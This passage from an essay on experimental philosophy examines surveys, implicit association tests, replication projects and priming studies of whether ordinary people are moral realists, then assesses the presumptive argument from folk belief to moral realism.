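| Personal taste, because each individual settles what is right | Subjectivism | 28% | 7% |
| Superstition, because it assumes things that don't exist | Error theory | 3% | 4% |
| Exclamations such as "Yeah!", because it only expresses feelings | Non-cognitivism | 3% | 30% |

For the concrete tasks, participants read ten sentences, including "Martin Luther King was a righteous man" and a condemnation of Martin Shkreli for overpricing drugs that sick people needed. They marked the sentences they considered moral and completed the disagreement and truth tasks only for those.

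About three quarters of answers to the truth task treated moral sentences as ones that can be true or false. Pölzler and Wright left this task out of their totals because a relativist can give that answer as readily as a realist can. In the other tasks, 77 per cent of abstract answers and 89 per cent of concrete ones were anti-realist.

### Whether God counts as a mind

In their 2019 review, Pölzler and Wright give higher figures for the same study, 87 per cent and 92 per cent. Both pairs follow from the published tables. They differ because the review counts the answer that morality depends on God as non-objectivist, whereas *Anti-Realist Pluralism* counts it as a religious form of realism.

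| Treatment of the answer that morality depends on God | Non-objectivist, abstract tasks | Non-objectivist, concrete tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as objectivist | 77% | 88% |
| Counted as non-objectivist | 87% | 92% |
| Left out | 86% | 92% |

(The text of *Anti-Realist Pluralism* has 89 per cent where its table has 88, which looks like a difference in rounding.)

Pölzler and Wright defend the first classification on the grounds that God's commands might never change and might apply to everyone, and that most metaethicists require independence only from minds other than God's. The first reason concerns scope, which is separate from dependence on a mind. If objectivism requires independence from every mind, the review has the better classification. The choice makes little difference to these results because so few participants gave the religious answer, but in a more religious sample it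 could decide whether most people count as objectivists.

Another scoring decision matters more. Earlier studies counted as a realist anyone who said that one of two people from the same culture must be wrong. When Pölzler and Wright scored their disagreement task this way, the share of realist answers rose from 13 to 35 per cent in the abstract version and from 11 to 40 per cent in the concrete one. So a large part of the objectivism in earlier surveys could have come from cultural relativists. Even on this scoring, their participants gave fewer objectivist answers than Goodwin and Darley's students, whose answers to the disagreement task were objectivist about 70 per cent of the time. The choice of statements could explain the remaining difference, since Pölzler and Wright concede that they included nothing as extreme as murder or rape.

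### How many wrong answers there were to choose from

Most of the options were anti-realist. Someone who chose at random would have given an anti-realist answer two times in three in the theory and comparison tasks, three times in five in the metaphor task, and at least four times in five in the disagreement task with its follow-ups. Random choice would therefore have produced about 70 per cent anti-realist answers in the abstract tasks, where the researchers observed 77 per cent. In the concrete disagreement task, it would have produced between 81 and 94 per cent, depending on how the researchers scored unusual answers to the follow-ups, and they observed 88 per cent. They say in a note to their review that the design may have inflated the number of non-objectivist answers.

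These participants were not answering at random. Random answers to the four abstract tasks would all be anti-realist less than a quarter of the time, but 70 of the 117 participants gave four anti-realist answers. In a separate study, the disagreement task produced mostly realist answers about science and mostly anti-realist ones about conventions and preferences, as it should. But random answers to a single task would be anti-realist more than half the time, so 77 and 88 per cent should not be compared with 50 per cent.

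The results for individual sentences are also strange. Most studies find that people are most objectivist about wrongs that nearly everyone condemns, but here the share of realist answers was 25 per cent for Shkreli's prices, 2 per cent for racial discrimination and 0 per cent for adultery out of boredom. The last two sentences were worded permissively, for example that discrimination "is not wrong". If the researchers kept to their usual template, one of the two people in the discrimination dispute held that it is not the case that discrimination is not wrong, and the double negative probably made some participants lose track of who was condemning what.

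### Anti-realist pluralism

None of the 117 participants was consistently realist, which Pölzler and Wright defined as giving realist answers to all four abstract tasks and at least 90 per cent of the concrete ones. Half were consistently anti-realist by the same standard. Participants often switched between anti-realist views from task to task. In the theory task, 7 per cent chose subjectivism, compared with 47 per cent in the disagreement task, and only 18 people chose the same view in all four abstract tasks.

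Pölzler and Wright call this pattern anti-realist pluralism. On their account, many people think moral truth depends both on their own beliefs and on those of their culture. These people may think the truth of some moral sentences depends on the individual and the truth of others on the culture, or that the truth of every moral sentence depends on both to some degree. The study couldn't show which.

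People may instead have had no settled theory and chosen whichever option sounded best each time. Non-cognitivism sounded plausible to 30 per cent when the option mentioned expressing feelings and attitudes, but to 3 per cent when it compared morality to shouting "Yeah!". The explanations that Pölzler and Wright quote from participants also do not clearly show that the participants held the theories. One wrote that "senses of morality" come from culture, society and personal experience. A realist could agree, since people also get their beliefs about geography from schools and parents.

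The findings also come from one country, the United States. According to the Austrian Science Fund, which funded the research, Pölzler had planned to ask Austrians the new questions as well, but the project's final report describes surveys of Americans.

### Progress, knowledge and error

Brink thought that people show their commitment to realism by believing that we can make moral progress, know moral truths and be mistaken about them. But a relativist can believe all of this too. She may think, for instance, that a man errs about what is right when he misunderstands the standards of his own society. Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra therefore asked in *Moral progress, knowledge and error* (2022) what kind of progress, knowledge and error people have in mind.

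For each of the three, participants chose among three answers. On progress, for example, they could say that we can come closer to the objective truth about a question, that progress is possible only from the perspective of particular cultures or individuals, or that it isn't possible at all. The first study had 409 online participants, nearly all American. About half judged morality, social conventions, personal preferences and science in general. The others judged 18 particular statements, nine of them moral, such as that it is wrong to sell children on the internet.

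For the second study, Pölzler and colleagues wrote to philosophy faculties in the Netherlands, Germany, Austria and the United States, and kept the answers of 99 philosophers and philosophy students. They asked participants to report the commitments that guide them in ordinary life, and not to reason from any philosophical theory they held. The table gives the percentage of objectivist answers, averaged over the questions about progress, knowledge and error.

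| Subject | Online sample, in general | Online sample, particular statements | Philosophers, in general | Philosophers, particular statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 47% | 31% | 46% | 32% |
| Social conventions | 51% | 30% | 33% | 20% |
| Personal preferences | 48% | 24% | 30% | 16% |
| Science | 82% | 56% | 81% | 84% |

The online participants treated morality much as they treated conventions and tastes, and very differently from science. But the figures for the non-moral topics are hard to believe. Nearly half the answers about personal preferences in general were objectivist. The three scientific statements were that the earth is flat, that Boston is farther north than Miami and that water is H2O, and 54 per cent of the answers denied that anyone could be objectively mistaken about them.

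Pölzler and colleagues suggest that this doubt about science may be real, since Beebe and Sackris found something like it. But the most likely explanation of that result, as with Caesar's wine, is that participants misread the question. Here they may have thought that nobody could get such easy questions wrong, or that we can't make progress on a question we have already answered. If so, they would have said the same about selling children.

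The philosophers' answers are easier to trust, because they gave objectivist answers about the scientific statements 84 per cent of the time. They gave such answers about the moral statements only 32 per cent of the time. That was reliably more than for conventions or preferences, so they did not regard morality as a matter of taste, but they treated moral statements more like preferences than like scientific statements.

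One of the moral statements was that it is wrong to clean a bathroom with the American flag, which only 37 per cent of the online participants regarded as a moral matter. When Pölzler and colleagues grouped the statements as each participant had sorted them, instead of using their own categories, the moral statements attracted more objectivist answers than conventions and preferences did on all three questions, though still fewer than scientific statements.

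The second study surveyed philosophers to estimate what ordinary people would think if they were better informed. But as Pölzler and colleagues acknowledge, philosophers tend to be more liberal and less religious than other people, and either difference could affect their answers. Philosophers who have defended a theory for years may also be unable to put it aside for a questionnaire. The sample was small, so each figure for the abstract version is based on little more than 50 people.

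### Timing key presses

Enoch has a different complaint about surveys. He thinks the commitments that matter are those embedded in people's moral thought and talk, which they may be unable to report. *Implicit Metaethical Intuitions* (Wagner, Pölzler and Wright, 2021) looks for such commitments by adapting the implicit association test, which psychologists use to measure how closely people connect two ideas without asking them.

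In the test, words appear on a screen one at a time, and the participant sorts each as quickly as possible by pressing a left or a right key. In one round, the left key is for words about morality or social convention and the right key is for words about science. The participant presses left for "being honest" and "being polite", and right for "conducting measurements". In the other round, morality shares a key with science. Someone who connects morality more closely with convention than with science should find the first round easier and answer faster. The score is the difference in average speed between the rounds, divided by a measure of how much the participant's speed varies. Zero means the arrangement made no difference.

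Wagner and colleagues tested 213 Americans, once comparing morality with science and social conventions, and once with personal preferences in place of conventions. To highlight the contrast, they added "Objective" to the label for science and "Subjective" to the labels for conventions and preferences. Morality was closer to conventions than to science (average score 0.52) and closer to preferences than to science (0.37). Wagner and colleagues regard these effects as moderate and conclude that ordinary people lean towards non-objectivism at this level too.

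The test can detect that people associate two groups of words, but not why they do. Honesty and politeness both concern how we treat other people, and measurement doesn't, so a convinced realist might sort the words faster when morality and convention share a key. Some of the science words, such as "searching for correlations", were also technical, unlike those in the other groups. Wagner and colleagues raise these possibilities themselves and recommend treating the scores only as a measure of how closely related the terms seem. They add that morality's concern with human affairs may be part of why people see it as non-objective, and so may not be purely a distortion of the results, though the scores don't show this.

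Two other results make me doubt that the test measures views about objectivity. Participants connected "rape" and "genocide", which were among the moral words, with conventions rather than science at least as strongly as they did the moral words in general. It is very hard to believe that people think genocide is wrong in the way that bad table manners are. When the same participants answered ordinary questions about whether raping a woman is wrong, 67 per cent of their answers were objectivist.

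Wagner and colleagues also predicted that participants who gave more objectivist answers would associate morality more closely with science, but none of the correlations between the general scores and stated views differed reliably from zero. Careless key-pressing doesn't explain this, because each of the two tests was internally consistent. Yet the correlation between the tests was only 0.24, although they used the same moral and science words. People's hidden commitments may be independent of their stated ones, as Wagner and colleagues suggest, but the simpler explanation is that the test measures something else.

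Wagner and colleagues cite a 2017 brain imaging study by Theriault and others in which people's brains processed moral claims more like preferences than like facts. In later work by the same team, the regions we use to think about other minds were less active for moral claims that people had rated as more like facts. Morality and preferences both have a lot to do with other minds, whether or not moral truth depends on them, so these results may not show whether people are moral realists.

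The ordinary questions in the 2021 study are more informative than the key presses. Participants had no preliminary lesson, and the questions on each issue offered one objectivist answer and two others. Averaged over the tasks, 39 per cent of answers about morality were objectivist, compared with 16 per cent for conventions and 11 per cent for preferences. The figure was 22 per cent for whether Martin Luther King was brave and whether we have a duty to help the needy. Almost all of the variation between moral issues came from the difference between these two and the third, rape. When the researchers counted only the issues that each participant had personally classed as moral, 60 per cent of answers to the disagreement task were objectivist.

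### Questionnaires with many items

Any single question can be flawed, so psychologists often measure an attitude with many differently worded questions. Zijlstra did this in *Folk Moral Objectivism and Its Measurement*. In the first study, 404 online participants, some of them American, rated their agreement with 20 statements drawn from five views. One statement was "Without the existence of God, nothing is truly morally right or wrong". Zijlstra then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike.

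The statements expressing the five views fell into three groups. The first contained statements about God. The second combined statements that moral norms bind everybody with statements that they follow from more basic principles without exception. The third combined statements of cultural relativism with statements that there are no moral truths, though a philosopher would call those inconsistent. Zijlstra reversed the scores for the third group and named the result Independent Truth, so rejecting relativism and rejecting the idea that there are no moral truths both raise the score. The same three groups appeared in a new sample of 481 people.

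The questionnaire also predicted how people answer the disagreement task. In a third study, 203 participants read that a neighbour and a Mamilon tribesman disagreed about the familiar killing and stabbing. Together the three scores accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in whether participants said that one of them must be wrong, which is a lot for a questionnaire that mentions no particular crime. Belief in universal truth correlated at 0.54 with these answers, belief in independent truth at 0.51 and belief in divine truth at only 0.17.

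But the items measure less than the names of the scales suggest. A subjectivist, who thinks that moral truth depends on the individual, can reject both cultural relativism and the claim that there are no moral truths. She would then score high on Independent Truth while believing that moral truth isn't independent. The gap between Universal Truth and Independent Truth may also be due to the wording of the items. People score high on Universal Truth by agreeing with statements and high on Independent Truth by disagreeing with them, so people who agree readily with almost anything would score high on the first and low on the second. If they also agreed readily when asked about harming those who break norms, the two scales would relate to willingness to harm in opposite directions, as Zijlstra found.

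Collier-Spruel and colleagues set out in the same year to define and measure relativism as a personality trait separate from tolerance. Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra cite their work among the few solid findings on how metaethical views relate to religious belief. A general relativism score suits that purpose because it ranks people from more to less relativist. It is less suited to finding out whether ordinary people are realists, because someone who is an objectivist about robbery and a relativist about abortion will score somewhere in the middle, together with people who are unsure about both.

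Wright takes the separation further in a book on how to study objectivism, with separate chapters on measuring whether people regard a statement as moral, as truth-apt, as objectively true and as universally true.

### Do taught answers count?

The lesson in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* may have prevented some misreadings, but it also changed the participants whose views it was supposed to reveal. People who had never thought about metaethics spent about 45 minutes reading researchers' summaries of six theories and choosing among them. Their answers may show what people think after such instruction, but little about what they thought before it. Pölzler and Wright accept that prompting people to reflect may have affected the results, and that the checks may have selected people who enjoy hard thinking.

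Their main reply is that philosophers asked for reflective judgements. This works well against Brink, who wrote that he wasn't making "a prediction about the likely results of a Gallup poll" and wasn't interested in "unreflective and untutored" views. It works much less well against McNaughton, who appeals to what moral experience is like, because a lesson on truth-aptness can't show how a killing strikes someone who sees it. Pölzler and Wright draw much the same distinction in their review, saying that different versions of the presumptive argument need different evidence.

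Even for Brink's purpose, a lesson provides only part of the reflection needed. The speakers in Kauppinen's ideal conversation hear objections and revise what they say. The participants here learned which answers were available, so they were better informed than people in an ordinary survey, but nobody challenged their opinions. For example, nobody asked those who compared morality to convention whether slavery had been right in societies that approved of it.

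It is also unclear how well the lesson teaches. In a pilot, Pölzler and Wright asked whether people who call a moral sentence true mean that it matches the facts or are only repeating the judgement, but they dropped the question because the written replies showed serious misunderstandings. People may not take even a plainly stated theory literally. In most of their 2025 experiments, Moss and colleagues asked about other people's metaethical views, which makes a lesson unnecessary, but many participants still took a view about all moral issues to cover only some. Someone who agrees that morality is like social convention may likewise have only part of morality in mind.

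Pölzler and Wright also suggest that without instruction many people may have no definite view, and may form one only as they learn what the question is. Instruction then seems indispensable, but a view formed during the study depends on how the researchers present the options, and six summaries written by realists might have produced a different one. Even so, if morality doesn't strike people as objective until a philosopher explains the idea to them, the presumptive argument for realism loses its starting point, just as it would if they had been relativists all along.

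Some evidence suggests that the lesson wasn't responsible for the whole result. When Pölzler and Wright removed the bracketed explanations from the answers to the disagreement task in later research, participants still gave mostly anti-realist answers. They also report that Zijlstra tried to measure less reflective reactions with moral jokes like Enoch's, and that the results suggest most people are anti-realists about many issues at that level too. Objectivist answers were also in the minority in the studies without a lesson, at 39 per cent for Wagner and colleagues' ordinary questions. But 39 per cent is well above the 12 to 23 per cent in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, and the studies differ in their statements and options as well as in the lesson. To find out what the lesson contributes, researchers would have to give it to a random half of their participants and ask everyone the same questions.

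## Which findings have been replicated

Any single survey can produce a result by chance, so researchers repeat one another's studies. A direct replication follows the original design as closely as possible to see whether the result recurs. Sousa and colleagues did this when they repeated the experiment with the alien judge using its original stories. A conceptual replication changes something, such as the story or the age of the participants, to see how far the result extends, as Schmidt and colleagues did when they adapted the same experiment for children.

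A failed conceptual replication proves little, because anyone who believes the original result can attribute the failure to whatever was changed. If four-year-olds don't respond to an alien judge as students did, the reason may be that four-year-olds differ from students. Researchers then tend to publish the conceptual replications that worked and leave the rest unpublished, so a false finding can look well supported. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (Cova, Strickland and colleagues, 2018) therefore relied on direct replications.

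### Forty studies run again

A web page collecting replications in experimental philosophy already listed 99, of which 42 had failed. But people mostly repeat studies they find suspicious, so Cova and colleagues wanted a less biased sample. For their X-Phi Replicability Project, they listed 242 experimental philosophy papers published between 2003 and 2015. From each year they took the most cited paper and two others at random, except for 2003, which had only two papers. After replacing some studies that were too hard to repeat, they had 40.

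Twenty teams in eight countries ran the replications. Each team registered its plan in advance and recruited enough people to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. The median number of participants was 85 in the original studies and 183 in the replications.

The project measured success in three ways. The teams judged 31 of the 40 replications successful (77.5 per cent). Of the 37 studies that had originally found a statistically significant effect, 29 found one again in the same direction (78.4 per cent). Under the strictest test, a replication succeeded if its estimate, allowing for its margin of error, was at least as large as the original, and 24 of the 34 studies that allowed the comparison met this standard (70.6 per cent).

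A real effect can still be too small to support the theory that rests on it. Nichols and Knobe found that describing a more upsetting crime raised the share of people who held someone responsible in a deterministic universe from 23 to 64 per cent. A later analysis of several replications confirmed that the effect exists, but it explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

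### Why psychology did worse

In 2015 a group of psychologists called the Open Science Collaboration published the results of repeating 100 psychology experiments. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of research, counts 35 successes among the 97 that had originally reported a significant effect, or 36 per cent. Cova and colleagues suggest several reasons why experimental philosophy did better. Its effects seem to be larger, with an average correlation of 0.33 in the replications compared with 0.20 in psychology. Questionnaires are also cheap, so a philosopher who doubts a result can run the study again before publishing it, and philosophers may be readier to publish studies that find nothing.

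The best-supported explanation is that the two fields vary different things in their studies. Most experimental philosophers change the content of a story, for example by having an alien instead of a classmate make a moral judgement. Psychologists more often keep the task the same and change the circumstances, perhaps by distracting the participants.

| What the study varies or compares | Experimental philosophy: number of studies | Share that replicated | Psychology: number of studies | Share that replicated |
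|---|---|---|---|---|
| The content of the story or task | 31 | 90% | 34 | 65% |
| The circumstances in which people answer | 4 | 25% | 44 | 21% |
| The people who answer | 4 | 25% | 16 | 31% |

If psychology had run the same mix of studies as experimental philosophy but kept its own success rate for each kind, about 57 per cent of its studies would have replicated. The mix therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap between the two fields' replication rates. Some of the rest may come from how the two replication projects chose their experiments. Cova's teams normally repeated the first study in a paper, where experimental philosophers tend to put their most striking result. The psychologists' project told its teams to concentrate on the last study.

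### Where metaethics stands

Only three of the 40 studies were about metaethics, and all three replicated. They were one of Nichols's 2004 experiments, the first experiment in "Folk Moral Relativism" by Sarkissian and colleagues, and a 2015 study by Gunnar Björnsson and colleagues on whether someone can hold a moral belief without being motivated by it. An online atlas of replications also lists the Sarkissian experiment as successfully replicated.

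These three successful replications are only limited evidence about the field. All three papers were among those chosen at random, 85 per cent of which replicated, so three successes out of three would be the most likely outcome even if studies of metaethics were no more reliable than the rest. The sample did not include Goodwin and Darley's 2008 survey. To judge the field's main findings, we have to see whether other studies have obtained them.

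| Finding | Who has reported it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| People are objectivists about some moral issues and not others | Goodwin and Darley, Wright and colleagues, Beebe, Heiphetz and Young, Zijlstra | Strong, with the same questions and with different ones |
| People are less likely to say that somebody must be wrong when the judges come from distant cultures | Sarkissian and colleagues, Cova and colleagues, Khoo and Knobe, Sousa and colleagues | Strong, though its meaning is in dispute |
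| People are more objectivist when they think others agree | Goodwin and Darley, Beebe, Wright and colleagues, Ayars and Nichols | Strong as a correlation, with some experimental support |
| People who base morality on God are more objectivist | Goodwin and Darley in several studies, but not Wright and colleagues in 2013 | Fairly good |
| Objectivists are less tolerant of those who disagree | Mostly Wright and colleagues | Fairly good |
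| The wish to punish makes people more objectivist | Rose and Nichols | One team |
| Objectivism changes with age among adults | Sackris and Beebe, Pölzler and Wright | Conflicting |
| Brief reminders of God, death or disgust make people more objectivist | Several teams | Doubtful |
| Brief exposure to objectivism makes people behave better | Rai and Holyoak, Young and Durwin (2012), in *Moral realism as moral motivation* | Doubtful |

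The finding that people are more objectivist about some moral issues than others has the best replication record. Wright and her colleagues found this variation in three publications using Goodwin and Darley's questions, and other researchers found it using their own questions. Pölzler and Wright conclude that it does not depend on one dataset or one group of participants.

They are also confident that objectivism is linked to intolerance, but the three studies they cite for this all come from Wright's own group. A group that replicates its own work can also repeat its habits, such as using the same questions each time. Some support comes from outside the group, including Goodwin and Darley's 2012 study. *Intergroup tolerance leads to subjective morality* reports that in both a Turkish and an American sample, people who were more tolerant of other groups leaned more towards subjectivism.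 In Zijlstra's results, however, belief in universal moral truth was associated with more willingness to harm violators, but belief in independent truth was not. If that holds up, the link with intolerance may be specific to universalism.

### A question outside the subway

A priming experiment briefly exposes people to an idea and looks for an effect on what they think or do next. Young and Durwin tested whether the idea of moral realism would make people more generous. Durwin raised money on the street in Boston for a charity that helps poor children, and 138 people stopped to talk. He asked some of them whether they agreed that some things are just right or wrong wherever you come from. He asked others whether they agreed that our values come from culture and upbringing, so that moral questions have no absolute right answers. The rest heard neither question. People who heard the realist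 question were twice as likely to donate as people in either of the other groups, which didn't differ from each other.

Durwin knew the hypothesis and kept trying to persuade people who refused, so he could have pushed some of them harder without meaning to. Young and Durwin answer that they found the same basic pattern with fundraisers who didn't know the hypothesis.

The question's effect is harder to determine. All but one of the people who heard either question agreed with it, so they may have been going along with a friendly stranger. The realist question is also about universalism, which someone can accept without being a realist.

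The second experiment asked people online how much of $20 they would give to a charity of their choice, though nobody had to pay. Among the 191 people included in the analysis, the average was $9.86 after the realist question, $7.32 after an anti-realist one and $6.17 after a question about online studies. The difference between the realist and anti-realist groups was only just statistically significant. If the true difference were exactly as large as the observed one, another study of the same size would detect it only about half the time.

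No other team appears to have published a direct replication. The Turkish study *Meta-etiksel Görüşler Gerçek Ahlaki Davranışı Yordar Mı?* ("Do Metaethical Views Predict Real Moral Behaviour?") comes closest to testing the idea. It says that most earlier studies had small samples or measured everything at one time. It also reports that metaethical beliefs seemed to matter more for punishing people than for helping them (donating to charity is a form of helping).

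Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak reported a similar effect on dishonesty. According to Pölzler and Wright, participants primed with objectivism were less likely than those primed with subjectivism to cheat in a lottery or to say they would be willing to steal. This finding also needs an independent replication, because the best-known experiment on moral reminders and cheating has since failed one.

In that experiment, which Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published in 2008, people solved number puzzles and could cheat by overstating their score. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* describes how some of them first tried to recall the Ten Commandments and others recalled ten books they had read at school. The first group claimed 1.45 fewer solutions. When 19 laboratories repeated the study with 4,674 participants, they found no such effect, according to Medical Xpress'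 *No evidence that moral reminders reduce cheating behavior, replication effort concludes* (2018). Young and Durwin had cited the original as a precedent and suggested that earlier primes of this kind might have worked by making people think of morality as real, but there may have been no effect to explain. The failed replication doesn't refute Young and Durwin's own experiments, which used a different prime and a different outcome, but it makes them less plausible than they looked in 2012.

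### God, death and disgust

Other experiments prime people with something else and then measure their objectivism. Sarkissian and Phelan, and separately Yılmaz and Bahçekapılı, found that thoughts of God make people more objectivist, so the religious prime has slightly better support than the others. *Without God, everything is permitted?* (Yılmaz and Bahçekapılı, 2015) also tested the reverse, and found that a persuasive text arguing that moral truth is subjective affected participants' belief in God. But according to the subtitle of their later paper with colleagues, *Intergroup tolerance leads to subjective morality*, subjective morality is associated with reduced religiosity "but does not lead to" it.

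Yılmaz and Bahçekapılı also found that reminding people of their own mortality made them more objectivist. Psychologists disagree about whether such reminders reliably change attitudes on any subject, and some have failed to reproduce earlier results.

Cameron, Payne and Doris reported in 2013 that inducing disgust made people more objectivist about other cultures' practices, but the difference was only 0.09 on a five-point scale. If people's answers typically varied by about one point, an experiment comparing two separate groups would need nearly 2,000 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small. In *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?*, Kugler, Noussair and Hatch repeated three experiments on a related claim, that disgust makes people behave worse. They used three ways of causing disgust and 1,239 participants in all, and found no effect in any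 of the experiments. This is only indirect evidence against the 2013 finding, because they measured conduct, not metaethical views.

Small samples are a bigger problem when the true effect is small, because a small study then reaches statistical significance only if chance exaggerates the effect, and journals prefer to publish significant results. Early studies in this field were often small. Goodwin and Darley's first experiment had 50 participants, and Rose and Nichols's first had 71. Their size matters less for a difference as large as the one between responses to robbery and abortion than for the small effect of a picture or a leading question.

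### The dispute over differences between people

Three of the four replications that compared different groups of people failed. Edouard Machery, who took part in the project, objected to a summary of this result in the comments on Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?*, arguing that four studies are too few to generalize from. One of the three original papers had reported no difference between groups, so its replication counted as a failure because it found one. Other teams had already replicated the result of another, Machery's own finding that people from different cultures disagree about what names refer to.

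The third was a study by Grau and Pury, who linked people's views about what names refer to with their attitudes to replacing what they value. Jonathan Phillips, another member of the project, replied that the replication was large enough, with a better than 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Machery pointed out that published effects tend to be exaggerated, and calculated that if the true effect were half as large, the 422 participants gave only about an even chance of finding it. Phillips had put that chance at 83 per cent, but he had mistakenly entered 422 as the size of each group, and he conceded that the replication could have missed a small effect. Machery's caution proved right, because a large later replication did find the effect.

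Joshua Knobe, also a member of the project, thought that many reported differences between groups had failed to replicate, but that Machery's work was an exception. He asked whether a difference that only a huge sample can detect would still have the philosophical importance claimed for it. That question applies to the studies of age and personality in lay metaethics. If young people were slightly more relativist, that would interest a psychologist, but it would hardly show that old and young people mean different things by "wrong".

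Machery's study and Grau and Pury's both used a story in which a man called Gödel steals a mathematical proof and takes the credit. John has heard only that Gödel discovered the proof, and participants were asked whether John is talking about the thief or the real discoverer when he says "Gödel". In Machery's original study 56.5 per cent of the Western participants chose the thief, but in three later studies with American participants the figure was between 39 and 43 per cent. Justin Sytsma blamed the question, which participants could answer from John's point of view or from the narrator's, and reported that a clearer version gave more consistent results.

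### Getting the same wrong answer again

A finding can also replicate because participants consistently misread an ambiguous question. In four countries, about half of participants said that both sides could be correct in a disagreement about Caesar's wine. Few findings in the field have replicated so well across countries, but hardly anyone thinks this one shows that half the world's people are relativists about Roman history.

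Pölzler and Wright think the field's findings are reasonably reliable, meaning that repeated studies tend to get the same result. They worry much more about whether the questions measure objectivism. A direct replication doesn't help with this because it repeats the original question, including any faults. Researchers have to reword the question to prevent the suspected misreading and check whether they still get the same result.

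Sousa and colleagues repeated the alien-judge study with the original stories and got the original result. The effect largely disappeared when they described an alien that could feel and understand pain, so much of it seems not to have been about morality.

The finding that people treat some moral issues as more objective than others has been replicated with different question wordings. It appears when researchers ask who is mistaken in a disagreement, whether a moral statement is true, or which theory of morality sounds best, so a quirk in any one question can't explain it. But people are also more certain about robbery than about abortion, and that could affect their answers to all of these questions.

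## From what people believe to whether moral realism is true

Even if the gap between people's answers about robbery and abortion came entirely from their views about objectivity, it would still be a fact about people, and a realist who appeals to it needs an argument from that fact to a conclusion about morality. Realists usually use the presumptive argument. Jonathan Dancy, in a passage quoted in Loeb's *The Argument from Moral Experience* (2007), calls it "the main argument for moral realism" and perhaps the only one, since realists' other arguments serve mainly for attack and defence.

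The argument has three steps.

1. Morality seems objective to ordinary people, or they argue and deliberate as though it were.
2. If something seems to be so, or people act as though it were, we have some reason to believe that it is so, unless we have evidence against it.
3. So, unless we have evidence against it, we have some reason to believe that morality is objective.

The conclusion is deliberately modest, but it affects who has the burden of proof. Brink thinks it puts that burden on anti-realists, and McNaughton thinks that a realist then has only to answer objections. Even Mackie, who was defending a theory that conflicts with common sense, accepted that such a theory needs very solid support.

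Surveys bear only on whether ordinary people believe in moral realism, not on whether that belief is evidence for it. We can't generally infer that things are as they seem, since the earth seems to stand still but moves. Realists have defended the inference for morality in three ways, which Pölzler and Wright distinguish because each needs different evidence about ordinary people.

### Does realism explain the appearance?

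Brink argues that moral realism best explains why people argue and deliberate as they do. On his view, they look for moral facts because there are some to find, so lay opinion is evidence of those facts, as an effect is evidence of its cause.

Brink is concerned with people's tacit or reflective commitments, so the most helpful data would show that people treat morality as objective in how they act or after careful thought. The evidence would be stronger if societies had come to do so independently of one another. It would be weaker if people's answers shifted with irrelevant details, as they did when Beebe added a photograph of the person who disagreed.

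Even perfect data on what people believe would not by themselves show that moral realism is true. Loeb compares moral inquiry with prayer. People direct their prayers at God, but that doesn't support theism unless God's existence is part of the best explanation of why they pray. Likewise, realists need to show that moral facts help to explain why people have moral beliefs, and whether moral facts explain anything is a central dispute in metaethics. Loeb objects that an argument about who bears the burden of proof can't depend on first winning that dispute. If realists had won it, they would no longer need a presumption in their favour.

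In *Perspective Lost?*, Stefan Fischer (2022) illustrates the danger of relying on how things feel from the inside with the example of Danielle, who studies her own disgust for several days and concludes that disgustingness is a property outside the natural world that human minds can detect. Her theory fits everything she has noticed. Then a friend tells her that disgust evolved to keep people away from sources of infection, which explains why blood, rats and rotten food all provoke it. Fischer thinks that she should now be less confident of her theory, and that philosophers who infer the existence of non-natural moral properties solely from the experience of moral deliberation make the same mistake.

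The example is less troubling for realists who think moral facts are part of the natural world. Danielle can still say that blood and rats may both carry disease, whatever anyone feels about them. So an evolutionary explanation of a reaction can sometimes reveal what the reaction detects.

The explanatory defence also carries a risk for realists. If it is evidence for realism that morality seems objective, then finding that it doesn't seem objective must be evidence against realism. Suppose, with invented figures, that morality would have an 80 per cent chance of seeming objective to most people if realism were true, and a 60 per cent chance if it were false, since parents and priests could create the same impression. Someone who began 50 per cent confident of realism should become 57 per cent confident on learning that morality does seem objective to most people, but only 33 per cent confident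 on learning that it doesn't. The fall is larger than the rise because morality was likely to seem objective whether or not realism was true.

### Does ordinary practice need realism?

Russ Shafer-Landau defends the second step differently, arguing that realism deserves a presumption in its favour because it best justifies the way people talk, doubt and argue about morality.

Loeb suspects that this defence gains some of its appeal from the phrase "make sense of", which can mean explaining a practice or showing that it is reasonable. Historians need to explain why people hunted witches, but they don't need to show that the hunters had good reasons. Assuming that moral practice is justified in exactly the respects that anti-realists dispute would beg the question against them.

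Sinclair (2012), in *The Pretensions of Moral Realism*, thinks this objection goes too far. We would lose little by giving up talk of witches, but a great deal by giving up morality. If people stopped assuming that their moral opinions might be false, for instance, nobody could be argued out of one. He concludes that a metaethical theory should justify the features that make moral practice useful, but he denies that belief in realism is one of them.

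His example concerns two planets, Golgafrincham and Lamuella. On Golgafrincham, everyone who makes moral judgements also accepts moral realism. On Lamuella, people think that some acts are wrong, give reasons for their moral opinions and accept that they may be mistaken, but no amount of teaching would lead them to endorse realism. When the Golgafrinchans colonize Lamuella, the two peoples can still argue about how to live and negotiate the laws of their society. If so, the Golgafrinchans' realism adds nothing to the usefulness of their moral practice, and a theory doesn't have to justify that realism.

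Sinclair stipulates that the Lamuellans argue as seriously as their colonizers. Whether real people would is an empirical question, and a realist might predict that they would sacrifice less for what they thought right. Sinclair himself makes a similar prediction about error theorists. Richard Joyce has suggested that it may be useful to assume in daily life that some acts are wrong, even if none is. Sinclair replies that someone who accepted, all things considered, that no act is right or wrong would be reluctant to make a personal sacrifice for morality.

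For this version, data on how realist beliefs affect people matter more than data on how many people hold them. In Young and Durwin's fundraising experiment, a question that expressed realism doubled the donation rate. If other teams could reproduce the result, it would support the view that the belief is useful. Evidence that objectivists are less tolerant counts against this view, and Pölzler and Wright remark that intuitions about objectivity may do more harm than good.

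If perfect data showed that societies fell apart whenever their members stopped being realists, however, that would be an excellent reason to want people to believe in realism, but no reason to think it true. Hopster notes that moral practice can be worth continuing because it helps people live together, even if it doesn't give them an accurate picture of the world. This seems to me a decisive objection to any argument for realism that rests on usefulness alone.

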